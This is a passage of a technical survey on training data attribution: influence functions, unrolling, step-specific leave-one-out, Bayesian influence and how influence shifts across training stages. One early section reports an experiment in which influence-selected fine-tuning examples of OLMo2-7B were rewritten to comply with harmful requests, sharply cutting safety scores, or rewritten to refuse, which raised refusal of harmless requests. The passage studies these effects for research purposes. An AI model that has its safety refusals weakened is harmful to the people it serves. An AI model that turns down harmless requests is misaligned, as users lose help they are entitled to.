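Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) tested whether influence scores could help a developer make a model decline unanswerable questions more often. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with one to seven billion parameters. They then took the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples and either deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses.

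When Luo and colleagues deleted examples or gave them extra weight, the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses in the examples worked much better. Replacing the responses with refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

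They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives safety scores on two benchmarks, where higher is better. "Selected" examples are those EK-FAC ranked as most supportive of refusal.

| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
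| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the selected examples should have strengthened refusal, but both scores fell slightly. Rewriting examples had large effects, although on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse also made the model turn down harmless requests more often. Its score on XSTest, which measures this problem, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

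Because rewriting an example gives it a new gradient, rewriting doesn't test the influence function's prediction. The rewriting results show that the scores can identify useful examples to change, even when they fail to predict the effect of deleting them. Dai and colleagues got clear effects from removing a similar share of the data, perhaps because they trained their models from scratch. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that may already have learned much of the behaviour during pretraining.

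The size of the text unit being scored also matters. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text.

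Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. In models with up to one billion parameters, penalising about 2% of the tokens during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten without an unacceptable loss of fluency. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for the larger ones, but all the models trained on the same text. Matlin and colleagues note that the experiment does not show whether the method would work on a new corpus, or whether it would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used for the influence scores is included.

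## What a single score after training cannot show

Suppose a false rumour appeared twice in a model's training data, once near the start and once near the end. A developer may want to know which appearance had more effect, or whether the model was already repeating the rumour halfway through training. We have to vary the step at which the model trained on the rumour to compare the two appearances, and vary the checkpoint at which we measure the effect to find out how early the model repeated it. A static score doesn't include the training step or the checkpoint.

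In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use separate symbols for the step at which a text is used in training ($g$) and the checkpoint at which its effect is measured ($c$). They study how well a language model memorises its training texts, so each text is its own query. The effect of the texts used at step $g$ is the model's performance on them at checkpoint $c$, minus what it would have been without training on them. This effect is zero when $c$ comes before $g$, because the model hasn't reached those texts yet. From step $g$ onwards, it can grow, fade or persist to the end of training.

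### Skipping one update

To measure the effect of one exposure, we can rerun training and leave the example out of a single step. The rerun uses the same initial parameters, and every other update uses the same mini-batch as before. If the example appears in other steps, it stays there. Let $\theta_T$ be the original final parameters and $\theta'_T$ the final parameters of the rerun. The step-specific leave-one-out effect of example $z$ at step $s$ on a query $q$ is

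$$\Delta_{z,s} = \ell(\theta'_T, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

A positive value means that the exposure helped, as with ordinary leave-one-out.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced the idea in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to measure influence in networks whose developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Their version skips the example in every step that includes it, which is the same as skipping it in one step if training makes only one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues defined the single-step version in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* and named it trajectory-specific leave-one-out.

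### Two runs with the same endpoint

A model with one parameter can show what the final parameters leave out. Its loss on a number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, and it trains on one number at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, so each update moves the parameter halfway to the current number. The training set is 4, 4, 0 and 0. Run A starts at 0 and trains on 4, 0, 4, 0. Run B starts at −20 and trains on 0, 4, 0, 4.

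| Run | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | After update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| B | −20 | −10 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.25 |

Both runs end at 1.25, where the gradient for a 4 is $1.25 - 4 = -2.75$ and the Hessian is 1. With four examples, the influence function predicts that removing a copy of 4 changes the parameter by $-2.75/4$, or about −0.69. The prediction is the same for both copies in both runs.

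Now skip one copy's update and replay the rest:

| Skipped update | New endpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, update 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Run A, update 3 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Run B, update 2 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| Run B, update 4 | −1.5 | −2.75 |

The four effects differ by up to a factor of eleven. The Hessian here is exact, so a better Hessian estimate wouldn't help. Any formula that uses only the training set and the final parameters must give the same answers for both runs, because those inputs are the same. The correct answers differ between the runs, so no such formula can be right for both.

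Computing influence scores at earlier checkpoints doesn't solve the problem either. The next table compares these scores with the actual effect of skipping each update, at every checkpoint in run A.

| Quantity | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | After update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of skipping update 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Effect of skipping update 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
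| Influence score of either copy | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.38 | −0.69 |

The influence score changes between checkpoints but is always the same for both copies. After the first update, the copy that the run hasn't reached yet already has a score of −0.5. The score measures how sensitive the current parameter is to a 4 in the training set, whether or not the run has trained on that 4.

Lesci and colleagues go further and argue that influence functions can't be used at earlier checkpoints, because the standard derivation assumes that training has converged. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) avoids that assumption, so a developer can still interpret the scores as local sensitivities, although they don't separate one exposure from another.

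Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a small MNIST network trained for three epochs. They removed examples either from the last epoch only or from all three, keeping the batch order fixed. An example's influence score is the same in both cases, and the scores correlated only very weakly with the retraining results. Scores that took the course of training into account correlated strongly in both cases.

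### Traces of order in real networks

Even with many parameters, a network's final state may not reveal its training history, because completely different datasets can in theory produce the same network. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different mini-batches can have almost the same average gradient, so two datasets with no examples in common can lead to parameters that are identical to the precision a computer stores. The paper concludes that nobody can prove from the parameters alone that a model has "unlearned" someone's data.

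Networks can keep some trace of the order in which they saw their training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random strings so the model couldn't recognise them from earlier training. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last. It was more than 90% accurate, even on names it hadn't been trained on.

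This signal persisted through 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, after which the classifier was still about 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When the sets were mixed from the start, the classifier did no better than guessing.

So the final parameters of a language model may contain evidence of when it learned something. But the classifier needs examples with known training times, and it estimates only when the model trained on a name, not how much that exposure changed the model's answer to a query.

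### Unrolling the training run

We can estimate a step-specific effect without a new run if we know what happened at each step. Let $d_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ be the gap between the altered and original runs. Skipping example $z$ at step $s$ leaves out its part of the update, so just after that step the gap is

$$d_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

From then on, both runs use the same mini-batches, but their gradients differ because their parameters differ. If the gap is small, the difference between the gradients is approximately $H_t d_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the mini-batch at step $t$. Each later update therefore changes the gap to

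$$d_{t+1} \approx d_t - \eta_t H_t d_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, d_t$$

Applying this repeatedly up to the end of training gives

$$\theta'_T - \theta_T \approx (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1}) \; \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

Unrolling uses this formula, which Hara and colleagues introduced to data attribution. Multiplying its result by the query's gradient at $\theta_T$ estimates the change in the query's loss.

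The formula is exact in the one-parameter example, where the curvature never changes. At the first update of run A, the gradient for the 4 is $0 - 4 = -4$, so skipping it creates a gap of $0.5 \times (-4) = -2$. Each of the three later updates multiplies the gap by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the final gap is −0.25.

An exposure's effect thus depends on the gradient at the time and on the training that followed. Later updates shrink the effect most in directions where the loss on their own examples has high curvature. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early training text about quantum computing. If many similar texts follow, the model would have learned much the same thing without the early one, so that text has little effect on the final model, but its effect is more likely to last if few follow.

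When an example appears several times, Hara and colleagues add up the estimates for each appearance. The sum is a derivative with respect to the example's weight, so it can still differ from the effect of removing the example entirely. In run A, the effects of skipping each copy separately add up to −1, but skipping both changes the endpoint by −1.25. In run B, the separate effects add up to −4.5, but the joint effect is −6.25. The gap arises because skipping the earlier copy changes the parameter value when training reaches the later copy, and the sum doesn't account for that change.

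### How the steps merge into one total

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive influence functions from unrolling by treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant over a stretch of training.

Suppose that training uses one example per step, chosen at random from $n$ examples, and that the learning rate $\eta$, the average Hessian $H$ and the example's gradient $g$ stay constant. At each step the example has a probability of $1/n$ of being the one chosen. Its expected total effect over $T$ steps is then

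$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \eta (I - \eta H)^k g = \frac{1}{n} \big( I - (I - \eta H)^T \big) H^{-1} g$$

where $k$ is the number of updates that come after the exposure. If the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable and no direction is flat, $(I - \eta H)^T$ shrinks to zero as training continues. What remains is $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g$, the influence function's estimate of the parameter change from removal.

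With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the terms in the sum have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, starting with the most recent step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Both sets of weights add up to 1, but the four most recent steps account for 94% of the total in the first case and only 34% in the second. The influence function has the same value in both cases because it depends only on the total.

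In directions with low curvature, the total depends on how long training lasts. With a curvature of 0.001 and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but $T = 100$ steps of training multiply it by only about 49. Bae and colleagues show that adding damping of $1/(\eta T)$ to the Hessian has nearly the same effect as training for $T$ steps. Here the damping is 0.02, which gives a multiplier of about 48. Suitable damping can account for a short training run, but it doesn't show which steps mattered.

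### Influence over a distribution of runs

In practice, gradients and curvature change throughout training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, which measures influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes across runs, shows that the link between the two methods can hold despite these changes.

One measure of such a change is the difference in the average outcome, which the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses. Another is the change in variance. A third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein effect changed the average only modestly but made the models' predictions much more variable. Removing a different example shifted the average most. In an MNIST experiment, influence functions correctly identified images whose removal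 would make the results less variable.

We can approximate the distribution without retraining by taking several models trained on the full dataset and shifting each one's parameters by its estimated response to removing the example. Unrolling is one way to estimate that response. The paper proves that, in a long enough run, the unrolled response approaches the influence function plus a term for movement in flat directions. The result doesn't require a convex loss, but it does require that the learning rate shrink at a suitable pace, that the run settle at a local minimum, and that the removed example's gradient have no component in the flat directions there.

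The extra term matters because a neural network can have a valley of equally good minima. Removing an example may move the endpoint along the valley by an amount that depends on the history of the run, which the influence function can't capture. For logistic regression and similar models, the term is always zero. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the term was nonzero but had little effect, because moving in flat directions hardly changed the predictions. Late in training, the predictions from influence functions and unrolling correlated at about 0.9. They agreed more closely when the learning rate was smaller.

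The theorem gives influence functions a firmer basis in deep learning, but only for an example's total effect over a long training run that converges. A language model trained for a single epoch may stop well before it converges. Even at convergence, the total effect can't be used to work out how much each exposure to the example contributed.

The distributional view can also help in choosing which training data to remove. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports that, for vision transformers, influence-function scores that accounted for several possible training runs worked better for this task than scores for one fixed run.

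### Retraining methods average over order

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and datamodels lose the training history in another way. They rerun training, but their utility $v(S)$ depends only on which examples are in the set $S$. When researchers average $v(S)$ over seeds, they also average over the order of the data.

In the one-parameter example, suppose we start at 0, shuffle the four numbers and retrain without one copy of 4. Removing the copy lowers the endpoint by 0.71 on average over all possible orders, and by 0.25 to 1.75 in individual orders. If we start at −20 instead, the average drop is 1.96. Scores from retraining therefore depend on the starting point, unlike those from the influence function, but they are still the same for both copies.

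Lesci and colleagues point out that such averages measure memorisation by an architecture (a type of network and its training procedure) rather than by one particular model. This follows from the usual setup of the comparison, which researchers can change. They can save checkpoints during each retraining to see when models trained with and without an example begin to differ. They can also fix the step at which the example appears and compare early exposures with late ones.

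*Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) did something similar with 256 training examples. At each epoch, the researchers removed one example at a time, retrained for that epoch and recorded the change in loss. Some examples mattered mostly early in training and others mostly late. The method needs a separate retraining for every combination of example and epoch.

Averaging over order also helps, because results from one run may not apply to the next. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and scored blocks of 512 tokens by unrolling short windows of training, typically 100 steps. Within a run, the scores accurately predicted the effect of removing some of the blocks and retraining over the same window. But when they changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09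 with the old one.

Broader patterns did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. A developer planning another run could use that pattern, but would learn almost nothing from the ranking of individual blocks.

### Training in stages

Many models train in stages on different data. A language model, for example, may first learn from a huge collection of web text and then from a much smaller set of conversations. Bae and colleagues point out that influence functions cannot represent this sequence. Computing them on the combined dataset requires assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both stages, but the second stage may have undone much of what the model learned in the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

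In an extreme version of the one-parameter example, the parameter starts at 0 and is trained on ten 4s and then ten 0s, again with a learning rate of 0.5. It rises to almost 4, then falls to 0.004. Skipping all ten 4s would leave it at 0, so their joint effect on the endpoint is 0.004. But each 4 has a large gradient at the endpoint, and the influence function predicts that removing one would lower the parameter by 0.2. For all ten, the predicted fall is 2, about 500 times the actual one.

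The error comes from treating the 4s as if they were still influencing the parameter's updates at the end of training. Unrolling multiplies their effect by 0.5 for each update in the second stage, which correctly reduces it to almost nothing. If the second stage had not updated this parameter, the same formula would have left the effect unchanged.

Retraining can also account for two training stages, as long as the developer reruns both and keeps each example in its original stage. A method that shuffles the two datasets together would measure the examples' effects under a different training procedure.

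### Learners that affect their own data

Step-specific leave-one-out assumes that the later data would have been the same without the skipped update. This is true of a fixed dataset, but may not be true in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards for its own actions, or in language-model training that uses the model's own outputs.

Suppose a program estimates the reward from each of two levers and normally pulls the one with the higher estimate. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 1, but its estimate starts at 0, while the estimate for lever 2 starts at 0.4. The program pulls lever 1 once as a trial and moves that lever's estimate halfway to the reward, to 0.5. Lever 1 now has the higher estimate, so the program pulls it again and the estimate rises to 0.75.

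If we remove the first update but replay the second pull as it was, the estimate for lever 1 ends at 0.5, which is 0.25 lower than in the original run. But without the first update, the program would have pulled lever 2 the second time, so the estimate for lever 1 would have stayed at 0, which is 0.75 lower than in the original run.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows how the two answers are related. When we slightly change the weight of one update, the full effect on the final learner is

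$$\text{full effect} = \text{average replay effect} + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c) \, F(c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which its probability changes with the weight, and $F(c)$ is the learner's performance after that sequence. If the dataset is fixed, the probabilities don't change, so the second term is zero.

Rege proves that the two answers can even have opposite signs. In one two-round problem, the average replay effect is negative and the full effect is positive. More replays can't fix this in general, because two environments can give identical results for every replay of every possible sequence, yet differ in how their later data depend on the learner.

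If the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and we know the probability of each choice, we can solve this problem by reweighting the recorded runs according to how likely the altered learner would have been to take the same actions. This requires the original learner to have had some chance of taking every action that the altered one might take. The lever example fails this condition, because after the first update the original program was certain to pull lever 1 again.

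Replay is also a good approximation when the learning rate is small and the learner always keeps a reasonable chance of taking each action. The gap between replay and the full effect then shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate.

### When the finished model is what matters

Often nobody outside the company that trained a model can follow its training run. Sites such as Hugging Face, where many developers download models, usually provide the final parameters but not the checkpoints or the exact order of the data. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that someone with only the final model and the training data should ask how sensitive that model is to each example. Someone who can rerun training can ask how much an example contributed to the model, and someone with checkpoints can trace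 its effects through one run.

Wei and colleagues propose measuring this by warm-start retraining. They continue training the final model with and without the example, take the difference and average it over several data orders.

Runs A and B should get the same answer to this question, because they have the same parameter and training set and will respond identically to the same updates from now on. If we continue training to the minimum, the parameter reaches 2 with all four numbers and 1.33 without one of the 4s. The difference is −0.67 in both runs, close to the influence function's −0.69. The influence function's estimate was wrong for the effect of the skipped updates, but it is a reasonable estimate of the model's present sensitivity.

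Such sensitivity scores can show which examples still support a given prediction. They are less useful for explaining how the model acquired a behaviour, because an example can have a large effect early in training even if the final model is no longer sensitive to it.

Even for sensitivity, influence functions are not always the best choice. Wei and colleagues compared the estimates of several gradient-based methods with the results of actual further training on tabular data, images and text. Simple gradient similarity was sometimes very accurate at first, but became less so as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best.

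## How influence changes during training

A model's sensitivity to an example also changes during training. An example that helps with a query at one stage can do harm at another, so a score from the final checkpoint may have the wrong sign for an earlier one. Lee and colleagues, who call the study of these changes "stagewise data attribution", measured influence at successive checkpoints. Checkpoints from the middle of training are rarely at a minimum and often have a Hessian with no inverse, so the researchers used the Bayesian influence function, which doesn't require a minimum or an invertible Hessian.

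### The Bayesian influence function

An ordinary influence function describes how one set of parameters moves when an example gets more weight. The Bayesian version describes how an average over many nearby sets of parameters changes. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted it to single checkpoints by giving each set of parameters $\theta$ a probability proportional to

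$$\exp\Big( -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_j) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2 \Big)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the checkpoint. Parameters with a low training loss are more probable, and so are parameters close to the checkpoint. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second term favours closeness, much like damping. The influence of example $z_i$ on an observed quantity $\phi$, usually the loss on a query, is then

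$$\text{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}\big( \ell(\theta, z_i), \, \phi(\theta) \big)$$

This covariance equals the derivative of the average of $\phi$ with respect to the example's weight. Giving $z_i$ more weight makes parameters with high loss on $z_i$ less probable. If the query's loss is also high at those parameters, its average falls. The example therefore helps with the query when the BIF is negative and hurts when it is positive.

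Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint.
2. Take a small gradient step on a mini-batch, pull the parameters slightly back towards the checkpoint and add random noise.
3. Record the loss on every training example and query of interest.
4. Repeat many times, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariance of the recorded losses.

A model with one parameter shows how this relates to the ordinary formula. Suppose the loss on a number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The sampled parameters then follow a bell curve with some mean $m$ and variance $s^2 = 1/(n + \gamma)$, and the covariance between the losses on $z_i$ and $z_q$ is exactly

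$$(m - z_i)(m - z_q)\, s^2 + \frac{s^4}{2}$$

The first term is the product of the two gradients divided by the damped curvature, as in a damped influence function. The second term comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula leaves out because it approximates the query's loss as linear. This second term shrinks quickly as the dataset grows.

In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian influence function had about the same linear datamodeling score (LDS) as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK. On a small language model, the Bayesian influence function did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling there. Its estimates also depend on the step size, the noise level and $\gamma$, and researchers don't yet know the best way to set these for language models.

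At a given checkpoint, the model may not have trained on a particular example yet. Lee and colleagues treat such an example as having a weight of zero, so its score measures how the model would respond if the example were introduced. Like other scores computed at a checkpoint, the BIF can't distinguish an early exposure from a late one, but it does show how sensitivity changes from stage to stage.

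### Why influence can peak or change sign

Lee and colleagues based their predictions on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameters fit the data equally well. The theory divides the space of parameters into regions, called phases, and compares them by their free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over $n$ examples at the region's best parameters, and $\lambda$ measures the complexity of that solution. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. With little data, this can be the region of a simple solution, despite its higher loss. If a complex solution has an average loss 0.01 lower and a $\lambda$ 5 higher, it becomes the more probable one when $0.01n$ exceeds $5 \log n$, at about 4,200 examples. Near that point the probability is split between the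 two solutions, which makes this a phase transition.

Call the phases $U$ and $V$, and let $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ be their probabilities. If $\mu$ is the average loss within a phase, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_q) = \underbrace{\pi_U \text{Cov}_U + \pi_V \text{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{q,U} - \mu_{q,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

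Suppose the loss on a training example averages 3 in $U$ and 1 in $V$, the loss on a query averages 2 in $U$ and 1 in $V$, and the covariance between the two losses within each phase is −0.1. The table shows the covariance without the BIF's minus sign, so a positive total means that the example helps.

| Probability of $V$ | Within phases | Between phases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
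| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The example does slight harm before and after the transition but helps a lot during it. The between-phase part is largest when the two phases are equally probable, and for examples whose losses differ most between the phases. This part counts as harm if the transition lowers one loss and raises the other. The covariance within $V$ can also differ from the covariance within $U$, in which case the sign of the influence may change permanently.

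### Dogs, sparrows and pines

Lee and colleagues first tested these predictions on a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has two linear layers with 50 hidden units between them and learns to list the features of eight living things. Some features belong to all animals, and others only to birds or to a single species. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had already shown that such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

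The network learns each distinction at its own pace. The strength of a distinction in the network at time $t$ is

$$g(t) = \frac{s \, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/g_0}$$

where $s$ is its strength in the data, $g_0$ is its initial strength in the network and $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $g_0$ is one millionth, a distinction with $s = 2$ reaches half its full strength at $3.6\tau$, and one with $s = 1$ at $6.9\tau$. In both cases almost nothing happens for a long time, and then the distinction emerges fairly quickly, so learning happens in stages.

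While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the "dog" example helped with "sparrow" and harmed "pine". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" harmed "sparrow". The harm peaked as the network's internal representations of mammals and birds began to separate.

The between-phase part doesn't explain this harm, because learning to separate mammals from birds lowers the loss on both. The harm more likely arises because the network at first gives the dog and the sparrow much the same answer. Both are animals, so extra weight on the dog initially improves the answer for both. But if the correct value for "is a mammal" is 1 for the dog and 0 for the sparrow, a network that can't tell them apart does best by answering 0.5 for both. Doubling the dog's weight moves this best answer to 0.67, which is worse for the sparrow. The conflict disappears once the network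 can give them separate answers.

Lee and colleagues measured these changes in three ways. They estimated the BIF at successive checkpoints, derived the influence from the growth equation, and retrained the network without each example, comparing the losses with and without it throughout training. All three measures showed the same rises, falls and changes of sign.

The BIF agrees with leave-one-out partly because the published curves use the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. But the changes in influence don't depend on using the Bayesian measure. The mathematical derivation has no such settings, and Lee and colleagues also found the changes when they computed damped influence functions at successive checkpoints.

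In another test, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs, and added up the change in loss during each window. Removing "dog" harmed "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. This matched the BIF, which showed "dog" helping "cat" most around the first point and harming it most around the second. For "sparrow", the most sensitive period came earlier, since the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. The test measured losses only during the window, so it doesn't show whether a brief removal affects the final network.

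Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the main gap in their theory is the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. In the theory, probability moves between solutions as the amount of data grows, whereas gradient descent moves a single set of parameters and may be far from any settled distribution. A sampler held close to one checkpoint may also never reach the other solution, and its estimate would then omit the between-phase part of influence. The experiments show that influence changes in stages, but they don't establish that Bayesian phase transitions are the cause.

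### Repeated patterns and brackets

Lee and colleagues looked for similar changes in a language model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters and many public checkpoints. They grouped tokens by their role in the text and averaged the influence between groups. They used correlations instead of covariances so that tokens with highly variable losses wouldn't dominate, and they left out pairs of identical tokens.

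One group consisted of tokens that complete a repeated pattern. If "A B" appears earlier in a text and "A" appears again, a model can predict that "B" will follow. Parts of the network called induction heads learn to do this. The influence among these tokens reached a turning point at about step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Earlier research on Pythia had found that the circuit for this task began to form near the first of these steps and peaked near the second.

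The public checkpoints are too far apart to show this development in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Different sequences shared no tokens, so they had only the repetition in common. The influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while the influence between the first halves barely changed.

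Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training, but soon began to harm each other as the model learned to distinguish them. This was the average for the whole group, and some types of delimiter differed. Later in training, opening and closing square brackets came to help each other, as did curly and angle brackets, but parentheses did not.

### Changing the data while a circuit forms

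These measurements suggest that the same data should have different effects at different stages. Lee and colleagues tested this on a transformer with three million parameters by multiplying the loss on repeated-pattern tokens by four for 500 steps. They tried six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Every run had the same initial parameters and data order.

Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. In the window that started at step 2,000, it had little effect on the timing. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000, when the BIF among these tokens was quickly becoming more helpful, made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Because all the runs shared one initialisation, the exact window could differ for another seed.

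Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found related evidence using ordinary influence functions. For four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, they scored training texts by their influence on the behaviour of a particular attention head, using only that head's parameters. They then retrained the models over the period when induction heads form, either ignoring the gradients from the top-scoring texts or adding extra copies of those texts.

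Ignoring these texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the development of the heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. Many of the top-scoring texts were highly repetitive, such as XML data or LaTeX code. The heads eventually reached similar strength in every case, and they still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts. Because the selected texts mainly affected the timing of the heads' development, a score based on the finished model could miss much of their effect.

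An example's influence can also cancel out when added up over the whole run. If "dog" first helps "sparrow" and later harms it by the same amount, the total is zero. Lee and colleagues note that such a total may correctly describe the overall effect while hiding the example's effect at each stage.

### Early, middle and late training data

The checkpoint measurements show how a model's sensitivity changes, but not which part of the run affects the final model most. In 2024, Wang and colleagues, who defined the single-step version of leave-one-out, studied this by training Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large text dataset. They used an efficient form of unrolling to estimate each batch's influence on the final model's validation loss, and divided that influence by the batch's learning rate.

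During the run, influence was very high for a short time at the start, low for a long stretch afterwards, and then rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain the high start by the large early gradients. The gradients soon become much smaller, so later training doesn't erase all of the early effect. In the long middle stretch, gradients shrink only slowly, and the model learns much the same things from similar texts later in the run. The last texts are followed by the fewest updates, so their effects have less time to fade.

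Dividing by the learning rate makes the scores overstate how much the first and last batches changed the parameters, because the learning rate rose from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and then declined gradually. Wang and colleagues also used a formula for stochastic gradient descent, although they trained the model with AdamW. For GPT-2, Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch cut the rank correlation between scores and actual step-specific effects from 0.73–0.84 to 0.37–0.48. Errors also build up over the remaining steps, so scores for the start of training are the least certain.

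Wang and colleagues tested whether the pattern was useful in practice by selecting data at different times in training. For each batch, they drew twice as many texts as they needed and kept the half whose gradients were most similar to those from a validation batch. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. They report that this cut the extra computation by more than a factor of five. The result supports concentrating selection early and late in training, but it doesn't test the influence scores of individual texts, because the researchers selected texts by gradient similarity.

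GPT-2 models trained from scratch showed the same three regimes. But when Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence didn't rise at the end. The pattern may therefore depend on the model's starting point.

A different definition of influence can reverse the pattern. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as how much each text's update moved the parameters towards their final values. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, average influence was highest at about step 40,000 of 143,000.

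The two definitions can give different results, as in run A of the one-parameter example. The third update moves the parameter from 1 to 2.5, away from its final value of 1.25, so its contribution is negative by the distance measure. But skipping that update would lower the final value by 0.75, three times the effect of skipping the first update, which moved the parameter closer to 1.25.

Nishida and colleagues also found that the most useful kind of text changed during training. Across 18 Pythia configurations, literature tended to contribute more at the start, and text about science and technology became more important later. When they instead measured gradient similarity to validation texts from a particular subject, they didn't consistently find this shift. The shift may reflect movement in parameter space more than improvement on any particular task.

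### Past influence and future value

Matlin and colleagues argue that a text's large past contribution to an ability is not enough reason for a developer to add more texts like it. The text may have been important because it taught the model something new, and once the model has learned that, a similar text may add almost nothing. In the three-example table, all the utility of a model trained only on $a$ comes from $a$, but adding the copy $b$ would not change the utility, while adding $c$ would raise it by 0.3. Other texts may have contributed little so far because the model wasn't ready to learn from them.

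Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a data change as its effect on a chosen measure of performance, given the current checkpoint, the rest of the training data and the remaining training budget. The same text can have a different value if any of these changes. An influence score describes one completed run, so using it to choose future data requires a separate test.

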